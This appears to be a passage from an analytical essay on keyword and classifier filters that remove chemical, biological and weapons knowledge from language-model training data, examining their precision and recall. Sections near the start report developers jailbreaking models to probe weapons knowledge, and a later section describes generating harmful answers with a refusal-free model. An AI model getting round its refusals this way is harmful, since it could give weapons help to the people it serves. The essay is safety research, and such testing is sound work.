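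To demonstrate this, someone would have to pick out the dangerous pages from the millions of matches, train a model without them, and show that it lacked the knowledge even when jailbroken. The audit did none of these steps. It shows that a small team can search trillions of tokens with ordinary software, which is useful, but also that a list of names produces far more matches than anyone could read. The index can help developers look for dangerous text, but "ensure" overstates what it can do.

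The auditors note that Apertus does well on toxicity tests despite the huge number of abusive words in its training data. On a test of how often models produce toxic text, both Apertus models score 0.2, better than 11 of the 18 other models compared. These results show that a large count of terms in the training data is a poor guide to what a released model will do. The corpus may still have had an effect, because the scores are for the finished assistants, which had further training after pretraining.

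### Tests on the finished models

The Apertus developers tested the models for weapons knowledge separately from the search. They argue in *Apertus* that they must rely on a "training data-based inability to generate harmful answers", because anyone can strip the refusals from an open model. They therefore jailbroke the models before running two kinds of manual test, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

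In one test, the developers asked the models for instructions for making weapons from household materials. The models gave fragments that would look credible to the general public, but nothing complete or specific enough to be more useful than other easily found sources. In the other test, the developers gave the models procedures that experts recognise as dangerous and asked what would happen. The models gave only general safety warnings and did not identify any of the procedures as useful for a weapon in any of the languages tested. The developers judged that they had sufficiently mitigated the risk.

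The tests are better evidence about the models than the term counts, but they are limited. The developers do not give the number of prompts or any scores. The tests were about household weapons, so they provide little evidence about the rarer agents on the list. A model that fails to recognise a dangerous procedure may still be able to help with parts of it. Because nobody connected the tests to the search, the results do not show whether the models failed to learn instructions in their training data or were never trained on any.

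The developers also used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests in eight categories, one of which is chemical weapons. The larger model scored 10.3 on direct requests and 36.2 on requests with human-written jailbreaks, where lower is better. These scores pool all the categories and measure whether the model complies with a request, not whether its chemistry is correct.

The developers did test how training text affected the models' output, using old books. They added passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright works, to the corpus between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the models the start of a passage and compared the continuation with the original. On average, the models reproduced even the passages added 128 times no more closely than passages that were not in the training data. The developers had trained Apertus with a method designed to prevent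 word-for-word recall, and it seems to have worked for most of the passages. But a model may be able to explain a procedure it can't recite, so a similar test for chemistry would need to include questions about the content.

### Other searches of open corpora

Most large searches of training data look for things that are easier to recognise than weapons instructions. Xu and colleagues used their index of 83 terabytes to look for test questions that had leaked onto the web, because a model that has already seen them will score too well. They found up to 74.2% of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, was contaminated in this way.

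Searching for leaked test questions has a big advantage over the Apertus search. A test question is long and distinctive, so a page that contains it is almost certainly what the auditor was looking for, while a chemical's name is one to three words long and can appear on any sort of page. The test questions also come from a fixed list, so an auditor can work out what share of them the search found, but nobody has a complete list of the weapons instructions on the web.

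Researchers can also start from the model's answers. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* describes OLMoTrace, which finds long word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data within moments. If the jailbroken Apertus models produced a worrying fragment of a procedure, a similar tool could show whether they had copied it from a particular page. The developers could then remove that page before training the next version. A fragment that the models had paraphrased would not produce a match.

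## Why most keyword matches are not instructions

Precision is the share of flagged documents that contain what the auditor was looking for. Recall is the share of all such documents that the search flags.

Suppose an auditor wants pages that explain how to make aspirin and searches for the word "aspirin". The search flags 1,000 pages, of which five explain how to make it and 995 are health advice, advertisements and news. Five more pages explain the process but use only the name "acetylsalicylic acid", so the search misses them. The search's precision is 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5%, and its recall is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

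The Apertus auditors measured neither figure for their chemical terms. O'Brien and colleagues made more detailed measurements in biology, where they built a much longer list and tested it on labelled documents. The list caught nearly all the relevant ones, but it also flagged about one in 12 documents in a web corpus, most of them probably harmless.

### A term list for dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove proxy knowledge, which here means biology that is close to what a weapon maker would need but safe to publish and test. They took their examples from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about such knowledge. WMDP comes with research papers, some of which its creators labelled as containing proxy knowledge and others as general biology.

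The researchers built the list in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, read 15,231 of the proxy papers. It extracted scientific keywords that were unlikely to appear in general text.
2. The same model looked at each keyword again, on its own, and confirmed that it was relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers compared how often each keyword occurred in the proxy papers and in the general biology papers. They kept it only if the proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, a cutoff they chose by trying several values on a separate set of labelled documents.

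This left 6,178 terms. The 40% rule is fairly lenient, since a term can pass even if most of its occurrences are in general biology papers. The rule also compares one sort of biology paper with another, so it doesn't measure how common a term is on the web. A random sample of 100 of the terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". All three are relevant to disease research, but they also appear in course catalogues, travel advice and news reports.

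The researchers required at least two matching terms so that one stray word would not flag a document. Their paper puts the threshold at two or more terms in one sentence, more than two in the next, and one in a diagram. The blog post by O'Brien and colleagues gives two or more, which is probably right.

The two-term rule does not flag a novel that mentions a virus once, but a news report about a vaccine could easily contain two of the terms. Long documents are also more likely than short ones to contain two, whatever they are about.

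The list flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus, or about 34.5 million. It flagged 9.36% of the documents in a later training stage that contained more academic text. By comparison, the 17 chemical terms in the Apertus search flagged at most about one English document in 1,800.

### Precision on labelled documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on two sets of labelled documents:

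| Test set | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP papers and related documents | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The recall figures may be too high for ordinary web text, because the search terms came from papers much like those in the tests. The precision figures call for even more caution, because they depend heavily on how many relevant documents the researchers put in each test set.

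Proxy documents make up about 43% of the first set, by the researchers' counts, so flagging every document would have given a precision of 43% and a recall of 100%. The list's precision was higher, at 58%, but it must still have flagged about 53% of the harmless documents. Most of these were general biology papers, which a list of biological terms is likely to flag by mistake.

About 36% of the documents in the second set are relevant. The keyword list classified 54.73% of the documents correctly, while a search that flagged nothing would have got about 64% right. This test was particularly hard because the list had already flagged all the added web pages. A random selection would have included many more pages that the list could easily classify as irrelevant.

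Neither test set resembles a training corpus, in which far fewer than a third of the documents are relevant.

### Why precision collapses when the target is rare

A search cannot find more relevant documents than the corpus contains. That sets a ceiling on its precision:

highest possible precision = share of documents that are relevant ÷ share of documents flagged

Suppose that one document in 10,000 in the 410 million is truly relevant. That makes about 41,000 documents. The biology list flags 34.5 million, so even if it catches all 41,000, its precision is

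0.0001 ÷ 0.0842 ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

About 841 out of every 842 flagged documents would be false alarms. The one-in-10,000 figure is only an assumption, but the ceiling is easy to work out for others:

| Relevant documents in the corpus | Highest possible precision | Flagged documents for each relevant one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 84 ÷ 10, or about 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 84 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% | 842 |
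| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0012% | 84,200 |

At a precision of 0.12%, an auditor sampling matches at random would need to read about 2,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one relevant document.

The same list can therefore have a precision of 58% in a test and 0.12% in a corpus without working any differently. The full formula shows why. It uses the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless documents that the search flags by mistake:

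precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

If one document in 10,000 is relevant, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for every relevant document. To reach 50% precision, a search with nearly perfect recall could flag only about one harmless document in 10,000. Raising recall from 98% to 100% barely helps, because it adds only a few hundred relevant documents to the roughly 40,000 already found.

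O'Brien and colleagues also collected some evidence about precision on real web pages. They used Llama to classify about 75,000 pages that the list had flagged, and it labeled 8,538 of them (11%) as containing proxy knowledge. If those pages are typical, about 1% of the corpus both matches the list and contains proxy knowledge, as in the top row of the table.

Proxy knowledge includes a lot of legitimate virology and vaccine research. Instructions for a weapon would make up a much smaller share of the web, so a much smaller share of keyword matches could be instructions. The 11% figure also rests on a language model's judgement, which may differ from an expert's.

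A shorter list of more specific terms has a higher maximum precision because it flags fewer documents. If one English document in a million contained chemical weapons instructions, and the 17 Apertus terms matched all of them, precision could reach about 0.18%. That is 150 times the figure for the biology list at the same prevalence, but still more than 500 matched documents for each one that contains instructions.

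Keyword filters for other topics have the same problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a handwritten list of terms, such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator", meant to filter out text that depicts AI systems, or other intelligent non-human entities, in conflict with people. The aim was to catch all 230 such documents in a labelled collection of 529 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The text it flagged was mostly about science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government topics. A developer can usually reach 100% recall on a few hundred known examples by adding more terms, but each new term is likely to match more unrelated text.

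### Adding a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier as a second stage to separate relevant documents from false alarms. They built it from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. Searching the whole corpus for the listed terms takes little compute, and the classifier runs only on the documents that the search flags.

The researchers trained the classifier on these documents:

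| Source | Proxy knowledge | Other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labelled documents | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Versions rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by a language model | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

Nearly all the original documents were scientific papers, but relevant knowledge on the web could also be in a lecture transcript, a news article or a set of exam questions. The researchers therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite each proxy paper in all three forms. They kept every version of a paper in the same part of the data, so they never tested the classifier on a paper it had been trained on in another form. The labelled web pages were ones that the term list had flagged, so the classifier was trained on the kind of false alarm it would have to rule out.

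The classifier's harmless training examples included documents on chemistry, physics, economics, law and cybersecurity, as well as general biology. A developer could not reuse it to find chemical weapons instructions, because it has learned to treat chemistry as harmless. They would need a new collection in which experts had separated dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry.

The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer decides how high the score must be for removal. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would remove a document with only a 2% chance of containing proxy knowledge. The classifier reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold, so it is more likely to flag a long document by mistake.

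The choice of threshold makes a large difference to how much text the filter removes:

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Later-stage documents removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Term list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Term list, then classifier at 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
| Term list, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At the low threshold, the classifier cleared a little under half of the later-stage documents that the keyword list had flagged. At a threshold of 0.5, it cleared about 89% of the flagged pretraining documents. That is close to the share that Llama labeled harmless, which is expected because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

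Even if the stricter classifier kept every relevant document, the ceiling in the one-in-10,000 example would rise only from 0.12% to about 1.1%, so a rare target would still be hard to find by reading matches at random. An auditor would do better to sort the matches by score and read from the top.

The two-stage filter also mistakenly removes some unrelated documents. O'Brien and colleagues print a random selection of the documents it removed at the low threshold. The selection includes a news report about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about how to protect .NET software from reverse engineering, and a translation exercise with a sentence about drought monitoring. The researchers think translation exercises may confuse the classifier because they trained it only on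 English.

The researchers acknowledge that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates". They did not measure precision on the actual training corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. The few documents they print are too small a sample to estimate precision, but they show that a classifier reading the full text can still mislabel a document as disease research when it is about a subject that comes up alongside disease.

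### What the second stage costs

The complete two-stage filter added about 0.83% to the computing operations needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's review of flagged documents in the main part of their paper, but their detailed figures show that it covers much more:

| Job | Share of training compute |
| --- | --- |
| Labelling web pages with Llama | 0.14% |
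| Rewriting papers | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
| Classifying flagged pretraining documents | 0.22% |
| Classifying flagged later-stage documents | 0.02% |

Rewriting papers was the largest expense, at about half the total. A developer would pay for rewriting, labelling and classifier training only once, and could then use the classifier on other corpora.

The term list saves money because the classifier has to read only one document in 12. Classifying the entire pretraining corpus would have taken roughly 2.6% of the training compute, assuming that flagged and unflagged documents are about the same length. A developer who wants to avoid depending on a list of terms could afford that, but it would be a lot for an outside auditor.

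The filter's computation looks larger relative to training when measured in GPU time. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU hours, about 18% of the 15,632 used to train the model. The count of operations leaves out word matching on ordinary processors, and the GPUs may have been idle for much of the run while data loaded.

### Anthropic's comparison of methods

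Researchers at Anthropic compared several ways to find text about CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe five approaches, some of which they tried in more than one version:

| Method | How it judges a document |
| --- | --- |
| String matching on named entities | Measures the density of names from a list of harmful CBRN entities |
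| FastText | Weighs the words and pairs of adjacent words it contains |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two language models predict its text |
| Prompted classifier | Asks a large language model to apply written rules |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Uses a small language model trained on labelled examples |

String matching took the least compute of the methods. Unlike the biology list, it scores documents by density, which is the number of matches divided by the length of the document. A 300-word page that names aspirin six times has a density of 2%, while a 30,000-word book with the same six mentions has a density of 0.02%. This avoids penalising documents for being long. But a supplier's catalogue made up mostly of chemical names would score very highly, and a long manual that names its product once at the beginning would score close to zero.

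For holdout loss, the researchers either trained a model on harmful CBRN documents or put examples of them in its prompt. If this model predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful examples. This method and the prompted classifier both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

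F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high. The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The researchers did not score string matching because they had designed it to catch only some types of harm, so the comparison gives no precision figure for searching by name.

The researchers had no labelled data, so they made synthetic test documents. The harmless ones were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without the usual refusals. A set made this way would contain few, if any, of the news reports, safety sheets and histories that mention a weapon without explaining how to make it, and these pages cause most of the false matches in a keyword search.

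A classifier with a high F1 score on a test can also have very low precision on a real corpus. Suppose the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, and the best classifier had 96% precision and 96% recall. It would then have flagged 4% of the harmless documents. In a corpus with one harmful document in 10,000, the same classifier would have a precision of about 0.24%. Raising its threshold would improve precision but would probably lower recall.

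The ranking changed when the researchers filtered real pretraining text. They trained models on the filtered text and used the models' test scores to compare the fine-tuned classifier alone with two combinations. One combination added the prompted classifier as a second step. The prompted classifier had done best on the synthetic documents, but adding it slightly raised the models' scores on WMDP questions instead of lowering them.

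Chen and colleagues suggest that real pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also think that harmful content may be hard to define in written rules and easier for a model to learn from labelled examples. They tested the prompted classifier on real text only in combination with the fine-tuned one, so we can't tell how well the prompted classifier would have worked alone. The second step may also have cleared documents that the first had correctly flagged, which could explain the disappointing result.

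The other combination used the list of names alongside the fine-tuned classifier to flag documents, but this did not consistently improve the balance between safety and usefulness. The researchers think the classifier may already have caught much of the harmful content that contained those names. If so, a term list is mainly useful for searching a corpus with little compute, and adds little for a developer who can run a good classifier on the whole corpus.

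They chose the fine-tuned classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.939. They read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove, but do not report how many they read or how many were false alarms.

### The harm of removing too much

Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive CBRN filter mainly harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

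O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Their term list removed nearly a tenth of the training data with little effect on most benchmarks, and they expect better filters to remove far less. But standard benchmarks mostly test widely taught subjects and common forms of English, so they could easily miss a loss that affects a small field or a particular group of people.

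The best-known example is C4, an English web corpus made from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its developers removed any document that contained even one word from the Shutterstock list of obscene words. The Apertus auditors later used a version of the same list. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a copy made without this step.

Filtering with the list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, reducing the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the rest. This is probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word, and a single match is enough to remove the whole document, even if it is a book.

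Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by their vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, health, law or politics. Most of what the list removed was clearly not pornography, though 31% is not exactly its precision because it was also supposed to catch hateful text.

The errors also affected some groups of people much more than others. The researchers used a model trained on tweets to estimate which variety of English each document was in:

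| Variety of English | Documents removed by the list |
| --- | --- |
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

A model trained on tweets can only roughly classify the dialect of web pages, but the differences are too large to ignore. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. They recommended that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text.

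In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found that the same list still removes mentions of some groups more often than others. They ran seven filters on samples from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and counted the mentions of named people each one removed. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people with post-colonial origins, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. These percentages are lower than those for C4 partly because the researchers removed single sentences rather than whole documents.

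Different keyword lists removed different text. The most common matches from the Shutterstock list were about sex and nudity, while those from HateBase, a dictionary of hate speech, included the phrases "married to" and "of white". Classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions, but they also disagreed with each other. A second classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that a FastText classifier flagged as hateful. If a developer reports filtering out "harmful" text without naming the filter, readers therefore learn little about what was removed.

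Filtering mistakes can spread to other models when developers publish the filtered text. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), an essay on how censors could reuse safety methods, warns that somebody who filters or manipulates public data can influence models whose developers do not know about the changes. An honest mistake could have the same effect. If an overly broad term list removed pages on treating chemical burns from a public corpus, every model trained on that corpus would have less to learn from on the subject.

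Removing less text per match can limit the damage from false matches. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of the training text. Filtering tokens could reduce medical knowledge just as much as filtering documents, with less harm to knowledge of biology. Lowering the threshold could partly make up for a poor classifier, but this meant losing more harmless text.

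Even a precise filter has to remove a lot of text if its target is broad. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as their test topic, and their filter removed 20% of the tokens in an educational web corpus. They did not test how their results would change if the classifier made more mistakes.

Term lists work poorly for removing small pieces of text. A match shows where a compound's name appears, but the steps for making it may be several paragraphs away and may not repeat the name. Deleting only the matching sentence could leave the procedure in the corpus, while deleting the whole document would repeat the problem that Dodge and colleagues found in C4.

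## What a term list misses

An auditor can estimate precision by reading a sample of the matches. Recall, the share of relevant documents that a search flags, is harder to measure because it also depends on how many relevant documents the search missed, which nobody knows. Recall in the earlier aspirin example could be calculated as 50% only because the example included the number of missed pages.

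To conclude that a corpus contains no weapons instructions, an auditor needs to know how a search can miss pages that have them and roughly how many it misses.

### The many names of aspirin

Aspirin has a short and familiar name, but plenty of text about it doesn't use that name. In Canada, for instance, "Aspirin" is still a trademark of the drug company Bayer, so other companies label their tablets "ASA" or "acetylsalicylic acid". A search for "aspirin" would miss a page that contains only one of these:

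| Kind of name | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Trade name | Disprin |
| Common chemical name | acetylsalicylic acid |
| Abbreviation | ASA |
| Systematic name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid |
| Registry number | 50-78-2 |
| Formula | C9H8O4 |
| Structure notation | CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O |

A systematic name describes a molecule's structure according to international rules. The Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), part of the American Chemical Society, assigns registry numbers. Structure notation represents the atoms and bonds as a line of characters that a computer can use to redraw the molecule.

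The auditor could add all of these to the list, but some would match unrelated text. "ASA" also stands for the American Statistical Association, and caffeic acid, a compound in coffee, has the same formula as aspirin. The structure notation depends on which atom the writer starts from, so a list with only one of a molecule's many correct spellings will miss the rest.

Punctuation causes further problems. The inverted index built by Altemir Mariñas and colleagues splits text into words in a standard way, which breaks chemical names at hyphens and brackets. Aspirin's registry number, 50-78-2, becomes three separate numbers, so a phrase search for it also finds a table in which 50, 78 and 2 appear in a row. Aspirin's structure notation is split into eight fragments, such as "cc" and "oc1".

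Some chemists write aspirin's systematic name as "2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid" rather than "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid". The two names mean the same thing, but the index splits the first into four pieces and the second into three, so a phrase search for one misses the other. Allowing a gap between words would not help, because "acetyloxy" and "acetyloxybenzoic" are different words. A suffix array keeps the punctuation, but then a single missing hyphen prevents a match.

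Scanned books and papers add their own errors. Software that converts a scan to text may read the last two letters of "aspirin" as an "m", producing "aspirm". If the word is split across two lines, the text may contain "aspi-" and "rin". Elasticsearch's fuzzy queries allow at most two changed letters per word, so they would find "aspirm" but neither half of the split word. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues mainly used phrase queries, which allow no misspellings.

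Names also differ between languages, sometimes by more than a letter or two. Converting accented letters to plain ones doesn't help with Russian, which uses a different alphabet. German joins nouns into single words, so a page about "Aspirintabletten" has no separate index entry for "aspirin". The Apertus auditors searched for chemical terms in only eight languages.

### Pages that never name the product

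A longer list can fix many of the misses above, but it can't catch a page that describes how to make something without naming it in any form. Research chemists often number their compounds and write "compound 3" throughout the experimental section, with the structure in a drawing that text extraction discards. A school worksheet may refer to "the product" or "the white crystals". A website may spread one lesson over several pages and name the product only on the first, and a web corpus treats each page as a separate document.

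If the auditor searched for equipment and laboratory operations instead of names, the search would return a large part of the chemistry in the corpus, because those words are common in ordinary chemistry.

A term list misses any text outside the index. The Apertus index covers about 57% of the training tokens. If relevant pages are spread evenly across the training text and a search finds 80% of those in the index, its recall over all the training text is about 46% (0.80 × 0.57).

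### Why lists of single names fit chemistry badly

People who enforce chemical weapons treaties have dealt with the problem of naming chemicals for much longer than AI developers have. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, lists controlled chemicals in three schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty. Before member states added more chemicals in 2019, the schedules contained 29 single substances, three small groups totaling 15 compounds, and 11 structural families, according to an OPCW presentation (2019).

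A chemical family is a fixed molecular core with one or more positions where different groups of atoms can attach. Every compound that fits the description belongs to the family, even if no one has made it. The number of possible compounds grows quickly as more variation is allowed. For example, methyl salicylate, which gives muscle rubs their wintergreen smell, has a core and a chain with one carbon atom. If the chain can instead be any saturated chain of up to ten carbon atoms, branched or straight, there are 879 possible compounds, not counting mirror-image forms. If a second position can vary in the same way, there are 879 × 879, or about 773,000.

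The treaty's chemical families already have too many known members to list by hand. OPCW slides give about 32,000 registry numbers for scheduled chemicals and describe the number of such chemicals as limitless. The OPCW's *Online Scheduled Chemicals Database* (2022) has up to 35,849 entries, and its introduction says the families make an exhaustive database impossible. Member states had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024). That is more than 130 times the number of terms on the Apertus list.

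Registry numbers don't solve the problem. The OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019) repeats advice from the organisation's scientific board against relying on these numbers alone to decide whether a schedule covers a chemical. One reason is that close variants of a molecule have different numbers. Aspirin, its injectable lysine salt, and the version with heavy hydrogen atoms that laboratories use as a reference each have their own number.

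A term list only needs to cover compounds that people have written about, and computers can easily search for tens of thousands of terms. A list built from the OPCW database would cover far more than 17 names, but it would still miss any family member that has no registry number and that no state has declared. It would also miss a page that describes a whole family in general terms, as chemical patents often do. The schedules also leave out some substances that armies have used as weapons, such as chlorine, the gas released at Ypres in 1915.

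### Matching structures instead of names

Customs officers face a similar task when they check an export form against the control lists. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) describes how this check can fail. The form may use a synonym that isn't on the list, and the researchers give 11 names for one controlled chemical as only a partial selection. The form may give the registry number of a variant. The chemical may belong to a listed family, which even a trained chemist needs time to work out. The description may contain so much other information that the officer looks up the wrong part.

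The researchers at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, and American University built a prototype that compares structures. It works like this:

1. The user enters a name, registry number or structure notation.
2. The program converts it into a drawing of the molecule and puts the drawing into a standard form.
3. It checks the result against a database of single chemicals and families from eight control lists.

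In this approach, "aspirin" and "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" lead to the same drawing, so it doesn't matter which one the exporter wrote. The database stores the definition of a chemical family, so the program can recognise members that nobody has listed.

The prototype worked in tests in 2022, but only under the right circumstances. It was poor at converting names and numbers into structures, and the testers had to look up missing information in outside databases. It also couldn't pick the relevant details out of a form or process many chemicals at once. American University has since released a free web tool by Stefano Costanzi, the chemist whose group built the prototype. This tool also translates names into structures and checks them against the families.

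A corpus audit would be harder than a customs check. A customs officer already has the chemical's name and only needs to identify it, whereas a program searching web pages must first find the names in running text. Errors can occur at both steps, so a program that recognised 90% of the chemical names and converted 90% of those correctly would identify only 81% of them. It would have to process about 5.3 billion documents in the English part of the Apertus index alone.

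Matching chemical structures instead of names would cover synonyms, variants and families, a large improvement over a list of 17 names. It would not help find a page that describes a procedure without naming its product. The matches would still only be mentions, so most would be harmless.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

The best-known measurement of recall comes from a lawsuit. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested an IBM search program on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company's lawyers were using in its defence. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each question.

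Two lawyers wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals who knew the case and the program turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for changes, and the paralegals searched again. Each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They picked out parts of the unretrieved collection that seemed likely to contain some, and gave the lawyers random samples from those parts to judge. The lawyers didn't know they were reading samples rather than their own search results. Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests this way and used the other 11 to check their methods.

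| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 19.6% | 79.0% | 100% |
| Recall | 2.8% | 20.0% | 78.7% |

Only one of the 40 searches reached 75% recall. True recall was probably even lower, because these figures do not count relevant documents outside the sampled parts as missed. That may be why the paper's summary gives "less than 20 percent", as does a follow-up article, Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*.

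The searchers had no easy way to notice what they had missed. About four in five of the documents they read were relevant, so the program seemed to be working well. They knew the case thoroughly, but nobody could remember everything in 350,000 pages. Having the lawyers run the searches themselves made no clear difference. On five requests, the lawyers' average recall was 15.2% and the paralegals' was 10.7%, a gap that could easily be chance with so few requests.

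Most of the missed documents used different words from the search terms. One set of searches concerned an accident, which many documents called an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". Critics tended to write "accident", while people who might be to blame used milder words. The minutes of one meeting began with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. For a third, the searchers used four terms, and the researchers found 44 more.

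In one case, the researchers followed a piece of equipment through five names, finding each new name in documents that turned up when they searched for the previous one. They still had names to follow when they ran out of time, after more than 40 hours.

Other documents listed the parts of something without using the general term for it, so a search for "steel quantity" missed documents that gave the number of girders and beams. A procedure that doesn't name its product poses a similar problem. Misspellings such as "guage" for "gauge" also hid relevant documents. Scanning has since introduced errors into the article itself. In a copy on an Indiana University website, "COMPUTING" at the top of the first page has become "COhfPUTlNG", which is three edits from the original, too many for a fuzzy query to match.

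The 20% figure does not apply to searches of training data, because the paralegals had to keep their results short enough for a lawyer to read and so often required several words to appear together. Each extra required word lowers recall. If 70% of the relevant documents contain one word and 60% contain another, and the two occur independently, only 42% contain both. The searcher also has to think of both words. Blair and Maron estimate that a search requiring five words would find under 3% of the relevant documents, even if the searcher had a 70% chance of thinking of each word and each word had a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document.

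A developer filtering a corpus does not need a short list of results and can flag a page for containing any of thousands of terms. Chemical names are also more distinctive than "accident". A long blocklist should therefore have much higher recall than the lawyers' searches, but with many more false alarms. The developer could still misjudge that recall, as experienced people did badly in the lawyers' case. They saw no sign of their error because the search was well made and the results were relevant.

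Blair and Maron's test took six months, involved two researchers and six support staff, and cost almost half a million dollars. They mention earlier experiments in which full-text search did better, but these used collections of only a few hundred documents.

### Testing the 98% figure

O'Brien and colleagues call the 98% recall of their biology blocklist near-perfect and suggest that the filter probably catches the vast majority of documents with proxy knowledge. That depends on how well the test documents represent the web.

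The first test set has 9,782 relevant documents. Of these, 2,444 are research papers from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. They were not used to make the list, so they are a fair test of whether it works on other papers of the same kind. The remaining 7,338 are versions of those papers that a language model rewrote. The rewriting varies the style, but a rewritten virology paper will probably keep many of its technical terms.

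The second test set adds 1,027 relevant web pages, which sounds like a test on ordinary web text. But the researchers had labelled only web pages that the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The arithmetic bears this out. A recall of 98.02% on the first set means that the list missed about 194 documents. If it missed the same 194 in the second set and found all 1,027 web pages, its recall would be

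(10,809 − 194) ÷ 10,809 = 98.21%

This is exactly the figure that O'Brien and colleagues report. The web pages raised the recall slightly without testing it.

The figure therefore shows that the list finds research papers and rewritten research papers. It tells us nothing about the 375 million pages in the pretraining corpus that the list did not flag. Some of those pages may be student notes, forum posts or laboratory histories that contain the same knowledge but use at most one technical term, and the two-term rule would miss all of them.

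How much this matters depends on how common such pages are. A language model judged that about 11% of the flagged pages it read contained proxy knowledge, which would make about 3.9 million in the whole corpus. The recall then depends on the unflagged pages:

| Unflagged pages with proxy knowledge | Pages missed | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
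| 1 in 10,000 | 37,500 | 99% |

For the term list to reach 98% recall on the web, no more than about one in 4,700 unflagged pages can be relevant. The rate may well be that low, since the list is long and the corpus is in English, but nobody has published a check.

### Sampling the unflagged pages

The check is simple in principle. Take a random sample of the pages that the search did not flag, and read them. If a share *p* of those pages is relevant, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is

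(1 − p)ⁿ

To get an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

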